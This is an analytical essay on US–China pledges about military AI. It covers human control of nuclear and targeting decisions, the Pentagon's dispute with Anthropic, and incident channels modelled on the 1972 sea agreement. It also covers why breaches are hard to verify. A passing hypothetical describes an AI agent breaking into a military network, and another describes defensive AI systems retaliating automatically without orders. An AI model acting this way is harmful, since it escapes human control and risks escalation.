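The Lima statement changed almost nothing in American policy. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and that year's Pentagon nuclear policy review contained a similar rule. In October 2024, weeks before Lima, General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, said that AI would help leaders decide faster but must never decide for them. That December, Congress passed a law stating as policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress was working on the law before Biden and Xi met, so the summit probably didn't cause it.

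China had not made such a promise with the United States before, so the Lima statement at least got Beijing to state its position publicly. China probably gave up little, because the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over nuclear weapons, and a machine that could launch them without the leadership's approval would weaken that control. Both governments chose to promise something they already had reason to do. The pressure on China to use automation may grow, because American officials believe it is moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. That would leave less time to decide and make automated analysis, which the statement permits, more attractive.

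For ordinary weapons, American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon directive revised in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the need is urgent. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would therefore be stricter than the directive under Bessent's broadest wording, but would add nothing to it under his narrowest.

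China's position has a similar gap. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. The definition covered only weapons that act without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what their makers expected. A drone swarm that its operators could shut down would fall outside it. In a later paper China distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which could still allow most of the weapons an army might want.

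Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China recognized that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. China had stated this concern publicly five years before Shenzhen, while continuing its own military AI programs.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon refused an enforceable limit on autonomous weapons. The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was using on classified networks, wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Under a Pentagon strategy issued that January, officials were to obtain the right to "any lawful use" of the models they bought. When Anthropic would not drop the exclusions, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to the military. A divided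 federal appeals court upheld one such designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October 2026.

During the dispute, a Pentagon spokesman said the department didn't want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed to something similar. The department objected that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful weapon. This is a serious argument, because a company that can withhold software during a war has power over the army that depends on it. The dispute therefore doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to remove people from decisions.

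The administration refused to make promises in a contract, where a supplier might notice misuse and a court could award damages. Nine months later, it announced a promise to China that had no published text. A government that wants to keep its options open would act this way, but so would one that objects only to a company setting military policy.

### A person approves the target

The United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026 and announced that it had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newspapers reported that the military used Maven, a system that combines intelligence and proposes targets, and that Maven included Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that the military used AI tools. He said the tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

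If Cooper was right, the strikes met every version of Bessent's standard, but they also show how little it may require. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten officers (an invented number) split the reviews, each working an eight-hour shift. They have 4,800 minutes in total, or less than five per target. In that time an officer can notice an obvious mistake but can hardly check whether the intelligence about a building is out of date.

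The Israeli magazine +972 reported a more extreme case in 2024. Its sources said that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on some targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts examined each target independently. Israel is not a party to the American–Chinese declarations, but its war raises the same problem, that a person can approve every strike and still have little influence on which people the army attacks.

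Chinese practice is harder to judge because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Western analysts know about its military AI mainly from doctrine, exhibitions and purchasing notices, which are better evidence of what the army wants than of how it would use the technology.

### Doctrine and purchases

Chinese military writers expect future wars to be "intelligentized", meaning that AI will speed up everything from reconnaissance to command. The Communist Party insists on its command of the army and doesn't like to delegate decisions, even to junior officers, which should favor human control. But Chinese leaders have also complained for years that many commanders can't judge a situation or make decisions well under pressure, so a machine that recommends decisions is attractive to the army.

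China has continued to buy military AI since the Lima statement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 Reuters described procurement records and patents for robot dogs, drone swarms and systems that used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that could carry out support missions by itself. In early 2026 Chinese television showed a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. A soldier supervising that many can choose a mission and stop it, but can't direct each drone.

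American plans go in the same direction. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. In its January 2026 strategy, it included a project for AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to strikes, and argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its makers intend. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and China's latest five-year plan as calling for the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

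None of these purchases breaks a declaration, because neither country promised to buy less. Still, the trend in spending shows no sign of restraint. A change in the weapons' design or in the rules for their crews would be more relevant, but neither government publishes enough to show whether there has been one.

### Votes at the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, calling for human control over such systems. About 115 states supported it. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, although the resolution roughly matched what Washington and Beijing had told each other in Lima.

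The vote doesn't mean that the United States rejects human control. Nuclear powers generally resist resolutions in which other countries tell them how to run their arsenals, and this one covered more than the final decision. But a norm becomes stronger when states repeat it in front of many others, who can then quote it back to them. Both powers could have done more to strengthen this one while giving up almost nothing.

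The United States also changed its vote on autonomous weapons. In 2023 and 2024 it supported General Assembly resolutions that called for more work on the subject. In 2025 it voted no, together with Russia and a few others, while more than 150 states voted yes and China abstained. These votes came before the 2026 summits with China, so they can't show whether the summits made a difference, but they provide a baseline for judging any later change.

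### A norm, a channel or cover

The best argument that a norm is forming is that the principle of human control survived a change of president. Trump canceled much of Biden's AI policy soon after he returned to office, yet his treasury secretary now claims credit for a promise of human control broader than Biden's. Both militaries also appeal to the principle. Cooper insisted that people made the final decisions over Iran. In March 2026 a Chinese defense ministry spokesman accused the United States of letting algorithms decide matters of life and death and warned of a future like the one in *The Terminator*. His choice of accusation suggests he thought some people cared about the rule.

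However, neither government has had to give anything up for this rule, because it doesn't specify how much the person deciding must know or how long the decision must take. No American or Chinese officer has had to explain a particular use of AI to the other side, at least in public, whereas Soviet officers had to explain particular maneuvers when they answered complaints at the annual naval reviews.

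There is a stronger case for the usefulness of the incident channel, because it doesn't depend on either side's restraint. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com. If a private company's AI agent broke into a military network, the victim might think the rival government had ordered the attack. A quick message could help, though the victim would still have to decide whether to believe it. The channel is also better confirmed than the Shenzhen understanding, because both governments named it in their official results.

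But on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish. China has also refused to use working telephone lines when it wanted to show displeasure. A channel run by trade officials could be even more vulnerable, since either side could close it in a tariff dispute. And an army that discovers a fault in its targeting software would have good military reasons not to tell its main rival.

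Those who see the declarations as cover can cite the order of events. The United States declined the A Coruña declaration, which had a published text and many witnesses, and later accepted an undefined understanding that only the two leaders could describe. Bessent called the result one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power, and AsiaOne quoted Bessent as saying that American labs had to keep their lead. Xi could appear as a defender of human control without making commitments about any weapon.

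Bessent answered that competition had nothing to do with it. He is right that two countries can race to build better AI and still agree that a person must order an attack, just as the American and Soviet navies kept building ships after their 1972 agreement. The race alone is therefore poor evidence that the promise is a cover. The promise's vagueness is better evidence, because a government that wanted its rival to rely on it would have reason to say what it applied to. Still, Bessent spoke the day after the summit, and leaders often agree on a principle before officials write the details. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

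### Whether voluntary texts delay a treaty

Human Rights Watch and other groups that campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that voluntary measures are no substitute for law. Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017 under a UN convention on conventional arms, and in 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. Over the same years, diplomats spent a good deal of time on summits and declarations. The campaigners say these gave governments something to sign when they were under pressure to negotiate a treaty, and made a weaker standard look sufficient.

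American conduct partly supports the charge. In December 2021 an American delegate in Geneva opposed a binding treaty and proposed a non-binding code of conduct as an alternative, not as a first step toward a treaty. The United States issued the Political Declaration little more than a year later.

Supporters of the declaration reply that it could not have displaced a treaty because none was achievable. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The United States and Russia were already resisting treaty negotiations in 2018, well before the first summit in The Hague. The declaration also covers AI outside weapons, including systems that sort intelligence or advise commanders. Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover these systems, although systems like Maven may already affect more strikes than fully autonomous weapons do.

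The votes since then mostly support this reply. Endorsing the Political Declaration did not stop most governments from also supporting the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. The United States voted against the UN resolution in 2025 and declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration three months later. If it had been using voluntary texts to avoid a treaty, it would probably have kept supporting them as pressure for a treaty grew.

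The charge may be fairer against governments such as those of the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits. They could have put the same effort into a treaty among willing states, as Canada and others did in the 1990s when they banned antipersonnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty might have made autonomous weapons less acceptable even to countries that stayed outside, but it would not have bound the two countries that spend the most on them.

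## Would rules built for ships and satellites work for military AI?

Rules like those of the 1972 naval agreement could work for AI-controlled ships and aircraft that operate near a rival's forces, because the rival can see what the ships and aircraft do. They would work much less well for AI that picks targets, advises commanders or operates inside computer networks. A rival usually can't see whether a person or a program made those decisions, and a government that let the rival check would risk exposing other secrets. This makes pledges about such uses, including those that matter most in a nuclear crisis, among the hardest to check.

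### Proposals for drones and incident reports

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces. They would tell each other about plans to send such craft into disputed areas, and their officers would answer each other's questions, perhaps over a hotline. The other side could observe a breach, such as an autonomous boat cutting across a warship's bow. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding. A year earlier, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had suggested confidence-building measures for military AI, also using the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as the example.

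Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules would be those that countries follow out of self-interest. For instance, an army has reason to spare soldiers who surrender, because killing them encourages the enemy to fight to the end. A country could also start alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If its rivals did the same, no autonomous ship would start a fight.

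Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, applied these ideas to the western Pacific in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Under his proposal, the United States would first declare that its existing rules for encounters with Chinese forces also cover uncrewed craft, and its allies would declare the same for the 2014 sea code. The American and Chinese militaries would then use their maritime talks to extend their own memorandum to these craft. Later they could agree on radio frequencies for them and promise not to blind drones' sensors or arm drones with nuclear weapons. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart 2024) adds that each side should warn the other when it loses control of a craft. Most reports would therefore go from one military to the other. A breach might be aiming a laser at a drone's navigation camera or failing to warn the other side about a runaway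 drone.

Shugart would let either side suspend all of these rules, except the nuclear one, at any time. A tabletop exercise about a crisis suggested that governments might do so, because drones let them pressure a rival without killing anyone.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on general-purpose AI models than on vehicles. It reports on a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, where participants suggested a shared database of security incidents caused by such models. Companies or governments would report unusual weaknesses and behavior, perhaps to a body like the emergency teams that deal with computer break-ins. Keeping an incident secret would be the obvious breach. But the participants didn't settle what counts as an incident, or why anyone would want to report one.

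The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has the same gaps. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, which may give Chinese officials another reason to hide failures.

Godek and Elmgren offer a more detailed plan in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The two governments would hold regular meetings modeled on their maritime talks, agree on what counts as an incident, notify each other when one happens and review it together. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would take part. Incidents involving physical weapons would go through existing military channels. Failing to give notice of an incident or refusing to discuss one would be a breach, and the other government would at least notice a refusal.

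### The drone lost over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), they dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone. According to The Conversation's *Downing of US drone in Russian jet encounter prompts counterclaims*, Russia also complained that the drone was flying toward Russian borders without broadcasting its position and had entered an area that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine.

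The 1972 agreement requires pilots to be cautious when they approach the other side's aircraft, but it covers only manned aircraft, which included the Russian fighters but not the drone. Shugart concludes that the pilots would have broken the agreement if the drone had had a crew. The Soviet-American agreement on dangerous military activities, reprinted in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990), defines aircraft more broadly, to include "any military aircraft". But its rules cover activities such as border crossings and the use of lasers, not close passes in open airspace.

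Washington and Moscow did use other channels. The American defense secretary and General Mark Milley each spoke to their Russian counterparts the next day. Milley said publicly that the interception was deliberate but that he didn't know whether the pilot had meant to hit the drone. The Pentagon then released footage from the drone's camera. *The Black Sea drone incident highlights the loose rules* (University of Waikato, 2023) describes the footage as showing a deliberate collision. So people disagreed about intent even with a human pilot and a video.

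Russia's defense ministry nominated the pilots for state awards instead of treating their conduct as a breach. OSW (2023), a Polish research center, thought Moscow was testing how far it could go and wanted the wreck so that it could study American technology. If that is right, adding "uncrewed" to the 1972 text would have changed little. Shugart also doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision.

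The case still helps in working out what an AI version would need. A pilot who passes close to frighten a crew needs someone to frighten, so if the drone had been flying itself, it would have helped the pilot to know that nobody was watching. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that paint, lights or a radio broadcast could show how autonomous a craft is. They also warn that governments would need strong reasons to mark their craft truthfully, and that many systems switch between modes. A marking could even invite harassment, because a rival would know that nobody was on board or watching.

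Both sides would have to agree in advance on what such signals mean. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which the American team thought it was showing restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A flashing light on a drone is unlikely to convey intent more clearly than people who were trying to be understood.

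An AI version would also have to specify who answers the radio. The crew of a remotely piloted drone can reply over a satellite link, but an autonomous one would need either a duty officer to reply or a standard automatic message. The rules should also cover drones that don't answer, since someone may be jamming them.

A person can understand an order to defend a claim without starting a war, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, but an autonomous system follows its programming even when the result makes no sense. Because its programmers need an exact distance, an agreement on autonomous craft would probably need the fixed distances that the United States refused to accept in 1972.

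Under the US–China memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military ships or aircraft without consent, but Shugart reads its definitions as excluding uncrewed warships. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. Losing an AI drone could be worse, because its software might reveal how it recognizes targets.

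The hardest question to settle is whether damage to a drone counts as an attack. A commentary published by CNN (2023) argued that the loss of one drone is no reason for war, and noted that the United States called off a strike on Iran in 2019 after Iran shot one down. If governments promised to treat drones exactly like crewed planes, they would face more pressure to retaliate for each loss. But if they said damage to a drone was never an attack, rivals could destroy drones freely.

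An article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, suggests that states already take more risks around uncrewed aircraft. The collision is weak evidence for this, because a Russian fighter had released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the same sea six months earlier. A reasonable compromise would require an explanation, the return of the wreck and perhaps payment, and leave the question of retaliation open.

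### What a rival can't see

Radar can detect a near collision or a satellite's fragments, but not a decision made by software. If a missile hits a truck, the people nearby can't tell whether an officer chose the truck, approved a computer's choice or had no part in the decision.

Shugart notes that autonomy depends mostly on software, so an autonomous drone can look just like a remotely piloted one. Some weapons already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy, can find targets with their own sensors. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon. Shoker and colleagues cite the controversy that followed as an example of how hard it is to tell what people and machines each contributed.

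An inspector could look inside the system, but the owner has good reasons to refuse. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of technology with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to examine more to find a breach. If the technology is part of many other systems, each thing they examine reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. Cooperation is hardest when both are true.

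The same AI image-recognition program can sort photographs of crops or of tanks, and an army may use related software for supply, intelligence and targeting. This makes inspection risky. The code that would confirm a drone can't fire without permission may also reveal what the drone takes for a tank, and an enemy who knows that can build a decoy.

China may be especially reluctant to accept verification. Shugart writes that Chinese experts tend to see it as an advantage for the stronger side, partly because some believe that the United States misused it against the Soviet Union. China also tends to want trust before verification, as it once wanted trust before any confidence-building measure.

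Even a visible rule can fail if following it puts a new weapon at risk. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. The old rules required warships to stop merchant ships and protect their crews, but a submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule requiring autonomous drones to broadcast their position would similarly expose them to attack in a war. Such rules are therefore better suited to peacetime encounters than to combat.

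### Updates, speed and private companies

A navy can change how a thousand drones behave with one software update, but it can't rebuild a destroyer overnight. A rival that watches a test on Monday may learn nothing about how the same drones will behave on Tuesday. If a country makes a promise about its software and then changes the software, the other side has very little time to respond, as with missiles that can be re-aimed within seconds.

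AI systems may also act faster than governments can talk. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in which one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity on a network, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side's system responds in two seconds and an official needs five minutes to reach a counterpart by phone. By then the systems could have responded 150 times. The delay could be much longer in Beijing, where Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks settling on a response "may take days if not longer".

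Jiang still wants a hotline for AI incidents, and it could be useful after the first exchange of fire. Before the other side's leaders decided to respond with missiles, a government could tell them that its system had acted without orders. To prevent the first exchange, though, both sides would need to build limits into their systems in advance, such as a rule never to shoot first. Neither side could check that the other's systems followed such a rule until a confrontation tested them. Shugart also expects the side that strikes first in a missile battle at sea to have a large advantage, so a country that followed the rule could put itself at a disadvantage.

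The third complication is that private companies develop most of the leading AI models. A navy can demand an explanation when one of its captains makes a mistake, but a company may learn of a dangerous failure before its government does, and may prefer to keep it quiet. Even at sea, a rival can't always tell who is responsible. Shugart gives the example of uncrewed boats that the company Saildrone operated in the Persian Gulf under contract for the U.S. Navy.

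The United States would also have to decide which office should receive companies' incident reports. AsiaOne notes that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others share the work. A military could make incident reports a condition of its AI contracts, much as regulators put the debris guidelines into licenses, but that wouldn't cover a model that anyone can download and adapt.

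### Visible conduct, notices, definitions and logs

The simplest reply that supporters of AI rules give to these problems is to make promises only about conduct that others can see. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a rival can watch how an autonomous drone behaves even if it can't read the drone's code. A rule that the drone must stay 500 meters from a destroyer applies no matter who or what is steering, so it also solves the problem of software updates. This approach doesn't help with an AI system that recommends targets in a headquarters, because rivals can't observe its effects until missiles arrive.

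Another reply is to give notice of tests. A country that plans to fly a swarm of 500 drones near a border could announce it beforehand, as countries do with large exercises. Governments could also publish how they test military AI without publishing the results. Horowitz and Scharre see a risk that a rival would use these methods to improve its own testing and build better weapons. Shoker and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that safety research is largely separate from research on performance, so countries can share their safety research and keep the rest secret. That may be true of a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but it is less convincing for weapons, because a drone that can reliably tell a tank from a bus is both safer for civilians and more useful in battle.

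A third suggestion, from Jiang, is for the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. American and Chinese experts have been working on vocabulary since well before the 2026 summits. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has parallel lists by the two national teams, who added nine terms in March 2025 and only one more by January 2026. Diplomats can at least use the lists to see where the two sides mean different things. A shared definition would make it harder for a government to argue afterwards that there had been no breach, but it wouldn't make a breach any easier to detect.

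The most interesting reply is to have weapon systems log each alert, what the software recommended, who approved the shot and when. The government could then run each day's logs through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and give the fingerprint to its rival. The rival couldn't read the logs from the fingerprint, but if the government later had to show an entry, the rival could check that nobody had changed it since. The Pentagon's AI principles already call for "transparent and auditable methodologies", so the American military has accepted part of the idea for its own purposes.

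Investigators have used records of this kind before to settle whether people or a machine made an error. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Shoker and colleagues put part of the blame on the ship's Aegis combat system, which they say first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. However, Navy investigators found from the ship's recorded data that Aegis had correctly shown the plane climbing while sailors reported that it was descending.

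A fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the record later, not that the record was true to begin with. A log also can't show that the person who approved a strike understood it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that real control is no longer possible by the time an AI asks a person to approve a particular strike. A log could include how many seconds the person took, which would expose the most careless approvals but also show the rival how fast the army can shoot.

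This secrecy affects what a rival can learn if a government refuses to show a log. Suppose that in one incident out of five nobody approved the shot, and that the government never shows the log in those cases. (These numbers are invented too.) If governments with nothing to hide show their logs 90% of the time, a refusal raises the chance that nobody approved the shot from 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

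Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government is guilty, and that a guilty government would always refuse to show its logs. If the logs contain so many secrets that even an innocent government would show them only 60% of the time, the chance that a government that refuses is guilty is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 38%. A log with only a time, a rank and a decision would therefore be more useful between rivals than a complete one, because innocent governments would be more willing to show it.

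### AI pledges ranked by the chance of detection

The ranking below starts from Shugart's list of what a rival can check about uncrewed craft and extends it to targeting, cyber operations and nuclear warning. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Pledge | What a rival can observe | Chance of detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed craft keep a fixed distance from crewed ships and planes | Position and speed, by radar and video | High |
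| Armed uncrewed craft stay out of an agreed area | Large craft, and sometimes their weapons | High for large craft, lower for small or underwater ones |
| Uncrewed craft carry agreed markings and answer the radio | Whether there is a marking or an answer | High if it is missing, low if it is false |
| Each side announces large tests | Drones, ships and missiles in motion, but not tests on a computer | Moderate |
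| Each side reports serious AI incidents | Incidents with effects outside the country | Moderate for those, low for the rest |
| Uncrewed craft never carry nuclear weapons | The craft, but seldom what is inside | Low |
| A person approves each strike | The strike, but not the decision | Low, perhaps moderate with logs |
| Only a person can start a cyberattack on nuclear command systems | Damage, often without a known attacker | Low |
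| People judge nuclear warnings for themselves | Almost nothing | Very low |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is large. In the captains' game, a government must put a weight of only about 0.36 on the future to keep its word if its rival catches nine breaches in ten, but 0.83 if the rival catches one in ten. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, belongs in the lower part of the table because it is about who decides.

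Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed the pledge on cyberattacks, under which only people could start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. The pledge ranks low because the victim would have to identify the attacker and then find out whether a person had given the order. Sisson's concern is still reasonable, because an attack by a faulty program could look like the start of a war.

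A pledge near the bottom can still be worth making if a government has its own reasons to keep it. Horowitz and Scharre think that a promise of human control over nuclear launches carries little risk for the other side, because most states would sign only if they already planned to comply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that human involvement in early warning may be a shared interest of the United States and China. But a selection effect is also most likely in such cases, because states may be signing pledges to do what they would have done anyway.

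This reassurance fails for a country that expects an enemy to kill its leaders at the start of a war. Such a country may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union reportedly had a semiautomatic one called Perimeter. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a state in this position might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. A rival would have almost no way to find out before the system was used.
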